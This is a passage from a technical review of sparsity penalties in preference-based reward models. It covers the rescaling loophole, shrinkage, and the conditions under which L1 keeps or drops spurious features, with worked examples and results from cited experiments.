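| Mountain Car | L1 on activations | 18 | 0.63 |

In Catcher, the activation penalty reduced both the number of live units and the overlap. In Mountain Car, it removed about a third of the live units but left the overlap unchanged, so the layer became narrower while the remaining units were active as often as before. The weight penalty did not reduce the number of live units in either game. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tuned λ and the learning rate separately for each method to get the best game score, so the differences partly reflect the penalty strengths they chose. The results still support the remark in *Practical recommendations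 for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) that a penalty on activations is "mathematically very different" from one on parameters.

More seriously, neither penalties on activations nor penalties on head weights prevent a single unit from mixing features. One active unit can compute closeness plus speed, and a layer with a single active unit looks as sparse as possible. In the earlier example, closeness and speed rise and fall together in every training pair. A unit that adds half of each therefore has the same activations on the training clips as a unit that reads closeness alone, apart from a constant that its bias can absorb. Each penalty is the same for both units, and only a penalty on input weights can differ between them. Such a penalty is harder to use in language models, because their inputs are words and have no separate entry for politeness or length. Yao and colleagues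 penalise the head weights of a model whose final hidden state has 2,048 entries. Their penalty selects among features that the model has already built, even if those features are mixtures.

### The rescaling loophole

A penalty on activations alone can fail completely, because a network can make its activations small without making any of them zero. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which unit k has the activation

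hₖ = ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is the list of inputs, wₖ the unit's input weights and bₖ its bias, a constant added to the total. ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to exactly zero. The variant that shrinks negative totals to almost zero also has the loophole, and its activations are rarely exactly zero. The score is the sum of vₖhₖ over the units, where vₖ is the unit's head weight.

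If training divides wₖ and bₖ by 10, the activation also falls to a tenth of its value, because ReLU(z/10) = ReLU(z)/10. Multiplying the head weight by 10 then restores the score:

(10 × vₖ) × (hₖ / 10) = vₖhₖ

Every score is unchanged, so the cross-entropy is too, but the activation penalty is ten times smaller. A factor of 1,000 makes it a thousand times smaller. The loss therefore has no minimum, and a layer with no zeros can have a penalty arbitrarily close to zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) states this symmetry for ReLU networks in general. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) warn of it in sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct another model's activations from a few active units.

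The same loophole exists when only the input weights or only the head weights carry a penalty, because training can shrink the penalised weights and enlarge the others. *spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) therefore recommends that anyone who puts an L1 penalty on one layer add a small weight decay to all the others, so that the model does not diverge.

Weight decay on the head closes the loophole because large head weights now cost something. Let A be a unit's average activation over the training data and v the size of its head weight. Their product q = A × v is the unit's average contribution to the score, ignoring its sign, and rescaling does not change it. With an activation penalty of strength λ and weight decay of strength μ, the unit costs

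λA + μv² = λq/v + μv²

A tiny v makes the first term large, and a huge v makes the second term large. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best compromise, v³ = λq / (2μ). Putting this back into the cost gives

smallest cost = 3 × μ^(1/3) × (λq/2)^(2/3)

so the cost grows with the two-thirds power of the contribution. With λ = 2 and μ = 1, it is 3 × q^(2/3). A unit that contributes 8 would cost 17 with a head weight of 1, 12 with a head weight of 2, and 20 with a head weight of 4. The minimum is 12, as the formula predicts. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Scalable Algorithms for Tractable Schatten Quasi-Norm Minimization*, prove a matrix version of this result, and they also show what other pairs of penalties produce. In the table below, u stands for the part of the product on the hidden unit's side.

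| Cost of one unit | Smallest cost when u × v = q | Eight units contributing 1 each, compared with one contributing 8 |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2q | The same |
| 2u + v² | 3q^(2/3) | 2 times as much |
| u + v | 2q^(1/2) | 2.8 times as much |

With a power below 1, the penalty is smaller when the same total contribution is concentrated in fewer units, so combining an activation penalty with weight decay favours sparsity more strongly than an L1 penalty on the contributions themselves. It also shrinks large contributions less, because each further increase adds less to the penalty. The disadvantage is that the penalty rises infinitely steeply from zero. A unit that has fallen to zero cannot become active again through small steps, however useful it might be, and which units stay active can depend on the random starting weights. Kolb and colleagues describe the same trade-off for penalties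 of this shape in general, which recover the right features under weaker conditions than L1 does but make finding the best solution NP-hard.

The first row of the table shows that ordinary weight decay, applied to the weights on both sides of a ReLU unit, already acts like an L1 penalty on whole units. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this "the secret sparsity of weight decay". Tien and colleagues used weight decay, so their reward networks were penalised in this way to some degree, yet the Reacher network still relied on joint speed. The penalty may have been too weak, but it also acted on units, while the problem was in the inputs.

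Fixing the size of the outgoing weights also closes the loophole. Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep each unit's vector of outgoing weights at length 1. In a reward model with a single score, each unit has only one outgoing weight, which would have to be 1 or −1, so the activation penalty would be a plain L1 penalty on contributions. Weight decay on the head would have no further effect because the squared size of the fixed weights is constant, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) points out.

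### A training run, step by step

Before training, the designer puts the inputs on a common scale so that the penalty doesn't depend on arbitrary units, as it did in the earlier example of speed. The usual method, standardisation, subtracts each input's average and divides by its standard deviation. Another method divides each input by its largest absolute value. Larsson and Wallin compared the two methods on four datasets, and in each one the L1 penalty selected different features depending on the method. In one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under standardisation all had zero weight under the other method.

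An L1 penalty can be biased against inputs that are always 0 or 1 and are rarely 1. Suppose two binary inputs have the same true effect, but one is on half the time and the other 1% of the time. By Larsson and Wallin's formulas for regression without noise, the signal that has to exceed the threshold is about 25 times weaker for the rare input if both are left unscaled, and about 5 times weaker if both are standardised. Dividing each input by its variance instead removes this bias, but makes the estimated weights noisier. The input that mattered most in Tien and colleagues' Itch Scratching task was of this type, a flag for the moment when the robot scratches an itch.

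Standardisation also lets inputs that hardly vary in the training clips have large weights on their actual values for a small L1 penalty. It divides each input by its standard deviation in the clips, so if speed has a standard deviation of 0.5, a weight of 0.1 on standardised speed is a weight of 0.2 on actual speed. This matters for reward models because a trained policy can make an input vary far more than it did in the clips.

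Training then proceeds by gradient descent, but the weights rarely reach exactly zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.4, the penalty moves a weight by 0.004 per step. A weight of 0.001 jumps to −0.003, then back to 0.001, and keeps alternating. In Ziyin and Wang's test on linear regression, plain gradient descent on the L1 loss never reached a sparse solution. One remedy is to zero all weights whose magnitude is below some threshold after training. Another is to apply the soft-threshold rule after each gradient step on the cross-entropy.

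Ziyin and Wang instead replace every penalised weight with a product of two numbers and apply ordinary weight decay to both. By the first row of the table above, this equals an L1 penalty on the product, but without the kink at zero that disrupts gradient descent. On all six gene datasets they tested, each with about 40,000 inputs and 300 examples, this method predicted more accurately than a network trained directly on the L1 loss. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 12.6% to about 60%. When an L1 penalty fails, the cause may therefore be the optimiser rather than the penalty itself. Activations do not have this problem, because a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero whenever its total input is negative.

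During training, some units die, meaning they output zero for every training input. The gradient through a dead unit is also zero, so the cross-entropy cannot revive it. The penalty is meant to kill some units, but others can die before they have learned a relevant feature. In Catcher, the activation penalty left only 38 live units, and the game score fell from about 11,660 to 10,670. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton suspect that the penalty killed too many units.

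*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports that the L1 penalty left more units dead on two collections of simple images, dSprites and Shapes3D, even though the researchers raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 over 50 passes through the data. The share of dead units was 41.7% on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D. On Shapes3D, only 86 of 8,192 units specialised in a particular property of the images.

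A unit that is dead, meaning silent on every training clip, can still activate when a policy produces new behaviour. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(speed − 5) and no training clip has a speed above 5. The unit then outputs zero throughout training and adds nothing to the activation penalty. If a policy spins the arm at a speed of 10, the unit outputs 5, and with a head weight of 1 it adds 5 to the score. Weight decay on the head gradually reduces this risk, because a silent unit's head weight has no effect on the training loss that would counteract the decay. Deleting dead units before any policy trains on the score is safer.

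The L1 penalty makes the surviving features too small. Soft-thresholding subtracts 0.4 from the weight of 0.9, even though that feature belongs in the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case for activations, in which a sparse autoencoder with one unit and λ = 1 outputs ½ when the correct output is 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that this shrinkage occurs even when training has found the correct set of active units.

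L1 subtracts the same amount from each weight, which changes their ratios. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would do little harm, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. Suppose the true reward gives closeness a weight of 0.9 and gentle movement a weight of 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 reduces these to 0.5 and 0.1, so closeness counts five times as much as gentleness when it should count 1.8 times as much. The reward model has kept the right features, but an arm trained on it would still move roughly. The usual fix is to retrain the selected features without the penalty. For sparse autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use one part of the network to select which units are active and another to set how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the first.

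### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The designer usually trains the model with several values of λ and tests each version on held-out comparisons. When all the weights of a linear reward model are zero, every P is 0.5, so each feature's pull is half its average difference between chosen and rejected clips. The largest of these pulls is the upper limit for λ, because above it every weight stays at zero and the model scores all clips equally. Zhu and colleagues derive a similar limit for Ng and Russell's method and suggest searching for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. In reward modelling, designers more commonly look for the λ that gives the best predictions, and Yao and colleagues plot test accuracy against penalty strength for this purpose.

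Held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing a λ that removes noise features. A weight on the thermometer may fit chance patterns in the training comparisons, but the held-out comparisons will have different ones, so held-out accuracy improves when λ is large enough to remove that weight.

The same check cannot detect a spurious feature, because the held-out comparisons contain the same correlation. In the earlier two-weight model, the L1 penalty is equal for all pairs of non-negative weights with the same sum, so no value of λ favours one such pair over another. With a looser correlation, speed can still improve predictions on the held-out pairs if the model captures closeness imperfectly. Removing speed then lowers accuracy, so a designer who selects for accuracy will choose a λ small enough to keep it.

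### Limiting the number of features directly

A designer can also set the number of units or connections in advance, which avoids shrinkage. The simplest option is a narrow layer, with perhaps four hidden units instead of 128. The model then computes the score from only four numbers, but each can be a mixture of all the inputs, and the model must use the same four units in every situation.

A top-k layer has many units but keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity term in the loss, so no penalty shrinks the activations. Different inputs can use different units, so a small k does not limit how many features the network uses overall. Units can still die. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, a top-k layer lost 34.4% of its units on dSprites, compared with 41.7% for L1. On Shapes3D, it kept 328 specialised units, compared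 with 86 for L1. The comparison is not quite fair to L1, which set over 99% of activations to zero, while the top-k layer set 90% to zero.

Pruning with regrowth starts with only a fraction of the network's possible connections. At regular intervals, the training program removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number elsewhere. One version, SET, adds connections at random, while another, RigL, adds those whose gradients suggest they would reduce the loss most. Muslimani and colleagues use RigL on the input layer of their reward model, where it can cut off whole inputs, and they found that it worked better than SET for learning from preferences. An input removed too early can return later, unlike a dead ReLU unit. But RigL adds connections to reduce the training loss, so an input such as speed can return as easily as closeness if it helps predict the labels.

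## When sparsity keeps the right features and when it keeps the wrong ones

An L1 penalty works very well even with many noise features. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that logistic regression with an L1 penalty requires a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Logistic regression is the calculation behind a linear reward model. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 triples the logarithm, whereas a requirement proportional to the number of inputs would rise a hundredfold.

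Ng simulated models with 100 examples and up to 1,000 inputs, holding out 30% of the examples to choose the penalty strength. When only one input was relevant, the L1 model's error stayed low even with 1,000 inputs, while the error of a model with a squared penalty rose rapidly towards the 50% expected from random guessing.

The theorem guarantees only that the L1 model will predict nearly as well as the best sparse model on new examples from the same source. A reward model that relies on speed can meet that standard as long as speed is correlated with closeness.

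Ng also proved a limit on rotationally invariant methods. A method is rotationally invariant if rotating the inputs, which replaces each one with a mixture of the old ones, doesn't change its predictions. Logistic regression with a squared penalty is invariant, and so is an ordinary neural network trained by backpropagation from suitable random starting weights. Such a method can't benefit from the relevant feature being a single input, because it would make the same predictions after a rotation that spread the feature across several inputs. For any such method, there is a problem with one relevant input on which the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

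This affects which part of a reward network to penalise. When the inputs rotate, the first-layer weights can rotate with them and leave every hidden activation and head weight unchanged. A penalty on activations or head weights therefore does not break the invariance, and Ng's limit still applies. A network can have very sparse activations and still need many comparisons before it ignores a hundred thermometers. A penalty on the input weights, either individually or grouped by input, does break the invariance. However, the limit is a worst case, and optimisers such as Adam are not exactly invariant because they adjust the step size for each weight separately.

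### What a sparse reward saves

Yao and colleagues carried this kind of analysis over to preference learning. The true reward is the weighted sum from earlier, with at most k relevant features out of d, and the rater chooses at random with Bradley–Terry or similar probabilities. Write "gap" for the difference between the scores of two clips. The error of a learned reward is then

error = (1/n) × Σ (learned gap − true gap)²

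where the sum runs over the n training comparisons. They prove how fast this error can fall as n grows. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Estimator | Error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible without sparsity | d / n | None on sparsity |
| Best possible with k relevant features | k log(d/k) / n | Small sets of features are not redundant |
| L1 penalty, slow rate | √(k log d / n) | None on correlations |
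| L1 penalty, fast rate | k log d / n | Restricted eigenvalue condition |

Suppose that 20 of 2,048 features matter. In the three rates that fall as 1/n, the numerator is then 2,048 for a method that ignores sparsity, about 152 for an L1 penalty at the fast rate, and about 93 for the best method in the table. At that fast rate, the L1 penalty needs roughly a thirteenth of the comparisons that the method ignoring sparsity needs. The best method would have to try every possible set of 20 features, of which there are more than 10⁴⁷. The L1 penalty comes close to the best method's rate with an ordinary convex optimisation, and the designer does not need to know k.

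Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons at the slow rate and twice as many at the fast rate. Both theorems use a penalty strength proportional to 1/√n, and a search over penalty strengths in simulation found the lowest errors with that same scaling.

The error measure is a problem for anyone who wants to train a policy, because it depends only on gaps between the training clips. If speed and closeness differ by equal amounts in every training pair, a reward that depends entirely on speed has zero error. The second part of the fast-rate theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned and true weights at the same rate, but only under the restricted eigenvalue condition. This guarantee is much more useful, because a reward with nearly correct weights stays nearly correct when an arm does something no clip showed, unless the inputs become very large.

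Yao and colleagues tested the theory on artificial comparisons with 100 features. The L1 penalty gave lower error than plain maximum likelihood, most clearly when the true reward was very sparse or comparisons were scarce. Every feature was drawn independently, so the irrelevant ones were all noise features and none was spurious.

They then trained language reward models, with the penalty on the head weights, on rm-static, which has machine-written answers, and SHP, which has human-written answers. When they trained the whole model on rm-static, a curve fitted through all the runs showed a 0.9% gain in test accuracy for models of both 70 million and one billion parameters. Across three models and both datasets, the best penalty strength beat no penalty by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they compare the best of about a dozen strengths with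 a single baseline, but the advantage held over a wide range of strengths.

When Yao and colleagues froze the one-billion-parameter model and trained only the last layer, accuracy rose by at least 3%. This is the better evidence because they set the penalty by the 1/√n rule without tuning it, and a frozen model with a linear head is exactly the setting the theory covers. It is still evidence only about prediction, since they did not optimise a policy for any of these rewards and leave that question to future work.

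### Two features correlated at 0.95

The restricted eigenvalue condition goes back to *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (2008) ("Lasso" is the usual name for linear regression with an L1 penalty). It requires that errors in a few weights show up in the predictions. Take any change to the weights that falls mostly on k or fewer features, in the sense that the absolute changes elsewhere add up to no more than three times the changes on those features. In the version that Yao and colleagues use, every such change must satisfy

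(average squared change in the gaps) / (sum of squared changes in the weights) ≥ 0.5

Now suppose closeness and speed are scaled so that each has an average squared difference of 1 between clips, and that these differences have a correlation of 0.95. If one unit of weight moves from speed to closeness, the average squared change in the gaps is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, and the squared changes in the weights add up to 2. The ratio is 0.05, a tenth of what the condition requires. For two features scaled this way, the ratio is one minus the correlation, so any correlation above 0.5 breaks the condition.

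If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the method may still work. *Restricted Eigenvalue Conditions on Subgaussian Random Matrices* (2009) describes conditions of this type as among the weakest known for results about L1, but the figure of 0.5 is a convention. The features in Yao and colleagues' simulations have an average squared difference of 1/6, so they fail the condition as written unless they are rescaled. If a smaller positive number c replaces 0.5, the usual proof still works, with a bound on the weights that grows as 1/c². At 0.05, the same guarantee therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, whereas with a perfect correlation no number of comparisons would be enough.

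The theorem doesn't reliably indicate how many samples are needed in practice. It treats the greatest possible distance between two clips as a constant, but under the condition, each of the d features has an average squared difference of at least 0.5, so the square of that distance is at least d/2. The constant in the bound gets worse as the distance grows. A better reason to believe the rates is that they match long-standing results for sparse linear regression.

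L1 can also pick the right feature when the condition fails. The arithmetic is simpler if we replace cross-entropy with half the average squared error in the gaps and assume unlimited data without noise. If the true weights are 1 on closeness and 0 on speed, a penalty of λ = 0.1 shrinks the weight on closeness to 0.9, which leaves an effect of size 0.1 unexplained. Speed can account for 95% of that, so the pull on its weight is 0.095. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so its weight stays at 0. The same holds for any correlation below 1. A squared penalty of the same strength gives weights of 0.64 on closeness and 0.31 on speed, so it moves nearly a third of the weight to a feature whose true weight is 0.

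The margin in L1's favour is only 0.005, however. With a limited number of comparisons and inconsistent raters, chance can easily exceed it.

### Speed that is always twice closeness

When the correlation is perfect, no margin is left, and which feature is kept depends on the units. Suppose the difference in speed is twice the difference in closeness in every pair. With weights a on closeness and b on speed, the gap in predicted reward is (a + 2b) times the difference in closeness. If the true reward is 1.5 × closeness, every pair of weights with a + 2b = 1.5 predicts perfectly. The last column gives the score for the spinning arm from the earlier example, at distance 3 and speed 10.

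| Penalty | Closeness | Speed | Penalty on these weights | Penalty on the true reward | Score for spinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Squared | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 5.1 |

The L1 penalty puts all the weight on speed, because a unit of weight on speed changes the reward twice as much as a unit on the other feature. The squared penalty uses both features and gives speed twice the weight of the other. This is less harmful, but an arm resting on the target scores 0 under both rewards, so a policy would learn to spin under either one.

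Standardising the inputs removes the bias towards speed. But it also brings back the earlier two-weight model, in which the L1 penalty favours neither feature, so the outcome depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. If closeness had had the larger numbers instead, L1 without standardisation would have put all the weight on closeness and recovered the true reward exactly, while the squared penalty would have kept some weight on speed.

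More comparisons from the same source leave the correlation in place. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports something similar in simulated robot tasks, where going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved ordinary reward models only marginally. The data have to change, and one option is to add pairs that differ in speed but are equally good, which Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call ties in *Selective Tie Learning*. Another is to collect comparisons in several settings where the correlation differs, as Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization does alongside a sparsity penalty.

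### One feature standing in for two

L1 can also go wrong at moderate correlations if a single spurious feature overlaps with several relevant ones. Suppose that raters of a language model's answers value worked examples and references, each with a weight of 1, and do not care about length. Examples and references are uncorrelated, but both make an answer longer, so length has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Shrinkage leaves an effect of size λ unexplained for examples and another for references. Length can account for 0.6 of each, so the pull on its weight is 1.2λ, which exceeds the threshold of λ. These are the best weights under squared error, again with unlimited data and no noise:

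| λ | Worked examples | References | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

No positive value of the penalty λ selects the right pair of features. From 0.7 up to 1.2, the model uses only length, so a designer who raises the penalty into this range to get a cleaner reward gets one that depends entirely on a spurious feature. Above 1.2, the model uses no features.

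*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) gives a general rule, the irrepresentable condition. Suppose we predict the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, multiply each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's true weight, and add up the results. The condition requires the total to be strictly between −1 and 1, but here it is 1.2. Zhao and Yu proved that, for linear regression, the condition is sufficient and almost necessary for L1 to find the right features, with the right signs, as data accumulate. The same reasoning applies to a Bradley–Terry model, except that the correlations are weighted, because comparisons with an uncertain outcome count for more.

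In Zhao and Yu's example, the irrelevant feature was two-thirds of one relevant feature plus two-thirds of another, plus some noise. With 1,000 examples and true weights of 2 and 3, L1 selected the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it, however weak the penalty became. When they changed the weights to −2 and 3, the opposite signs cancelled and L1 could recover the right set. So the outcome depends partly on whether the signs of the true weights happen to be favourable. For length in language models they probably aren't, since most of the things that make an answer longer and that raters notice are things they like.

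The condition becomes hard to meet as the number of relevant features grows. With q of them, it is enough for every correlation to stay below 1/(2q − 1), which is a third for two features and about 0.05 for ten. Zhao and Yu also generated random correlation matrices and counted how often the condition held:

| Total features | One in eight relevant | One in four relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
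| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

Correlations in real preference data are not random, so the percentages are only a rough guide. With one relevant feature, the condition holds unless the correlation is perfect.

The best defence of L1 here is that it may not need to select exactly the right features. At λ = 0.1, length has a weight of only 0.07, which falls to zero as λ does. A designer with plenty of comparisons can use a weak penalty and then delete every weight below, say, 0.2, which leaves the right two features. Zhao and Yu suggest this kind of thresholding, and also using L1 to shortlist features before searching within the shortlist. They attribute the failure to shrinkage, because the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero weight to compensate for the shrunken weights of the relevant ones. Penalties that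 shrink large weights less can therefore succeed under weaker conditions.

But all these remedies assume that the weights would be right without any penalty. If the model detects worked examples poorly, for instance by counting the word "example", length will improve its predictions and get a weight well above the cut-off.

Changing the data also works here. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses an L1-constrained regression for a sparse reward built from yes-or-no attributes. It adds generated pairs in which one relevant attribute changes and the spurious ones stay the same. Under the proof's assumptions, these pairs reduce the correlations between features, which is the change needed to address both this failure and the one at 0.95.

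### A rule with a rarely used half

So far the question has been which features to keep. A sparsity penalty can also damage the way a reward uses a feature that it keeps. Recall the term −|x| from the Feeding task, with x negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. A ReLU network needs two units for this:

−|x| = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

The first unit handles positions in front of the mouth, and the second handles positions behind it. With the first unit alone, every position behind the mouth scores 0, the same as the mouth, so the reward does not favour stopping at the mouth. The following result is calculated from the penalty formulas, not measured in an experiment.

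Let each clip be a single moment. In 98% of comparisons, one clip has the spoon at the mouth and the other has it 0.3 in front. In the remaining 2%, the other clip has it 0.3 behind. The rater always prefers the mouth. Suppose first that the two units are given and that the L1 penalty applies to their head weights. With both weights at zero, P is 0.5 for every pair, and the pulls have these sizes:

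front unit: 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.147

rear unit: 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003

Any λ from 0.003 up to 0.147 keeps the front unit and drops the rear one. The model then has to guess on 2% of the pairs, so it still gets 99% right. In general, a penalty on head weights drops a unit when the share of comparisons that involve it, times the average pull within those comparisons, is at most λ.

An activation penalty behaves differently because rarity reduces a unit's penalty in the same proportion as its pull. Fixing both head weights at −1 closes the rescaling loophole and leaves training to adjust how strongly each unit responds. The rear unit still has a pull of only 0.003, but it is inactive in 98% of comparisons, so it adds very little to the penalty. Per unit of response, the penalty is λ × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006λ for the rear unit and λ × 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294λ for the front one. Both units survive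 if λ is below 0.5, and both disappear above it.

If the head weights are free and carry weight decay, some of the bias returns, because the two-thirds power in the earlier penalty formula makes the penalty per unit of contribution higher for small contributions. The rear unit contributes 1/49 as much as the front one, so its penalty per unit is higher by a factor of the cube root of 49, or about 3.7. If only the head weights were penalized, the factor would be 49.

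An activation penalty has its own problem, because where the clips lie can make it favour the wrong unit. Suppose most comparisons are between positions 1.3 and 1.0 in front of the mouth. The unit ReLU(−x) has activations of 1.3 and 1.0 on these clips, while ReLU(x + 1.3) has activations of 0 and 0.3 and separates them just as well. The penalty favours the second unit for its smaller activations, but that unit's output keeps rising behind the mouth, much like the reward that the network learned in the Feeding task. The rear unit can correct this if some comparisons include positions behind the mouth, but no penalty can help if none do.

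A designer who wants to remove irrelevant inputs without losing half of a rule can group the penalty by input. Both units take x as input, so the grouped penalty on their input weights is √(w₁² + w₂²). If w₁ is 1, raising w₂ from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.005 to this penalty, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary L1 penalty. The grouped penalty has no threshold that holds w₂ at zero while w₁ is nonzero. It may still shrink w₂ a lot, but retraining on the surviving inputs without the penalty would undo the shrinkage.

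### Experiments with shortcuts

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested whether penalties remove shortcuts, their word for spurious features. Their models predict a number or a class and do not learn from comparisons. They divided the relevant features into known and unknown ones. The L1 and squared penalties apply to the shortcut and the unknown features, but not to the known ones. This exemption gives the penalties an advantage they would lack in the reward-model proposal, where the designer usually exempts nothing.

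In their synthetic data, the target was

Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

with C for known and U for unknown features. When the shortcut was a mixture of known features only, every method worked, because the model could get the same information from features that cost nothing. When it was S = −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, L1 put all the penalised weight on the shortcut. The arithmetic shows why. Y also equals 4C₁ + S, so a single weight of 1 on the shortcut replaces weights of 1 and 2 on the relevant features. Standardising the inputs, as Hong and colleagues did, raises that single weight to about 2.3, still less than 3. This is the earlier failure with length in a more extreme form.

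L1 and the squared penalty failed again when the shortcut was the target plus noise. Only one method worked in all three cases. It penalises each feature according to its estimated causal effect, and the experimenters had labelled the shortcut feature for it.

Another of their tests is kinder to L1. They varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown relevant feature, and measured the mean squared error on test data where the shortcut was random:

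| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the penalties become less effective as the correlation rises. The L1 penalty removed the shortcut completely at correlations up to 0.33, but at 0.41 it did no better than no penalty. A threshold condition like Zhao and Yu's would produce this kind of sudden switch. The squared penalty was worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above.

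Those last figures contradict one of the paper's theorems, according to which a squared penalty can only reduce the weight on a shortcut. In the example above with a correlation of 0.95, the squared penalty raised the weight on speed from 0 to 0.31. The proof bounds certain combinations of weights, not each weight separately. Hong and colleagues also show that, when a shortcut is an exact mixture of two relevant features with positive coefficients, L1 removes it if the coefficients add up to no more than 1. They add that standardising the data guarantees this, but it does not if the two features are uncorrelated. Standardising then makes the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so two equal coefficients would be 0.71 each and add up to 1.41.

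Neural networks did worse than linear models. With a penalty on the first layer of a small network, the methods failed even when the shortcut was a mixture of known features, which every linear model had handled. Hong and colleagues suspect that the network's depth is the cause, but the rescaling loophole may also be one.

The results on realistic data were mixed. In one task, a model classified handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in training and contradicted it in testing. A suitable penalty removed the reliance on colour, but performance was extremely sensitive to the penalty's strength. In a language task where negation words gave away the answer, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also harmed prediction. In predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, ten artificial shortcuts closely tied to the answer were hard to remove at all. In each case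 the experimenters could see which strength worked because they had test data in which the correlation no longer held. A designer with only ordinary held-out comparisons could not choose the strength this way.

### Are true rewards sparse?

Yao and colleagues' frozen-model experiment, which applied the penalty to 2,048 features, gives some indirect evidence on whether few features matter, but the results fit both a sparse reward and one in which many features each matter a little. On rm-static, about 4.5% of the features (roughly 92) remained with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. The numbers for SHP were almost the same. The count could rise with more data, instead of levelling off, even if a small, fixed set of features determined the reward, because the penalty halved over the same range, by the 1/√n rule, and a weaker penalty keeps more features.

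An L1 penalty can work even when every feature matters, as long as a few matter much more than the rest. In one of Ng's simulations, every input was relevant, but each had half the weight of the one before. L1 still clearly beat the squared penalty when there were many inputs, because a few features were enough to predict well.

Ignoring constants, the fast rate for L1 beats the ordinary rate only if k log d is smaller than d, where k is the number of relevant features and d is the total. With 2,048 features, that means fewer than about 270 relevant ones. L1 reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 13 with 20 relevant features, but only about 1.7 with 154. Small weights may also matter more for a policy than for prediction. People can care a great deal about a feature that rarely decides a comparison, such as whether an answer contains dangerous advice. Keeping that feature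 does little to improve average prediction, so a penalty chosen on that basis may drop it.

Whether sparsity keeps the right features also depends on what counts as a feature. In a language model, a penalty on the head weights helps only if the properties people care about line up with individual hidden units. Training the whole model with the penalty could make them line up, but the penalty improved accuracy less in that setting than with a frozen model. Full training had already raised the baseline and left less room for improvement, so the smaller gain does not show that the properties failed to line up with the units.

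## Tests in simulated robot control

Muslimani and colleagues came closest to testing the proposal directly. They put an L1 penalty on a reward model, used it to train policies in five simulated robot tasks, and compared the results with those of their own sparse method, R2N ("Robust-to-Noise"). R2N did better, but it also made the policy's networks sparse, which the L1 version did not.

### How R2N chooses connections

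Both versions build on PEBBLE, an algorithm that collects comparisons while the policy trains. Every 5,000 steps, PEBBLE uses a hundredth of its comparison budget on recent behaviour, so the budget runs out about halfway through the million training steps. The reward model stays fixed from then on. The rater is a program that compares 50-step clips by their true reward.

In the Cheetah-run task, the reward model takes 171 numbers about the state of the simulation as input. Its first hidden layer has 128 units, so a dense layer would need 21,888 connections. R2N deletes 80% of them at random before training, which leaves about 4,380. After every 100 weight updates, it deletes the 20% of remaining connections with the smallest weights, about 880. It then follows the RigL rule and adds the same number where the gradient of the loss is largest. The later layers stay dense.

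Noise features should lose connections in this process, because training on the labels does not move their weights consistently in any direction. Muslimani and colleagues tracked the average number of connections to relevant and noise features in two of the tasks, Cheetah-run and Walker-walk. Each feature started with about 26 connections to the first layer of the reward model. By the end of training, relevant features had significantly more connections than noise features in both the reward model and the policy's networks. The paper shows these counts only as curves.

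However, R2N cannot disconnect the noise completely. Only 17 of the 171 inputs in Cheetah-run are real. Even if each real input kept all 128 of its connections, they would account for only 2,176 of the 4,380 connections, and the remaining 2,204 would have to go to noise features. Because the number of connections is fixed, some must go to noise whenever fewer than 20% of the inputs are real. The reward model can still give these connections small weights.

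### Five tasks with mostly irrelevant inputs

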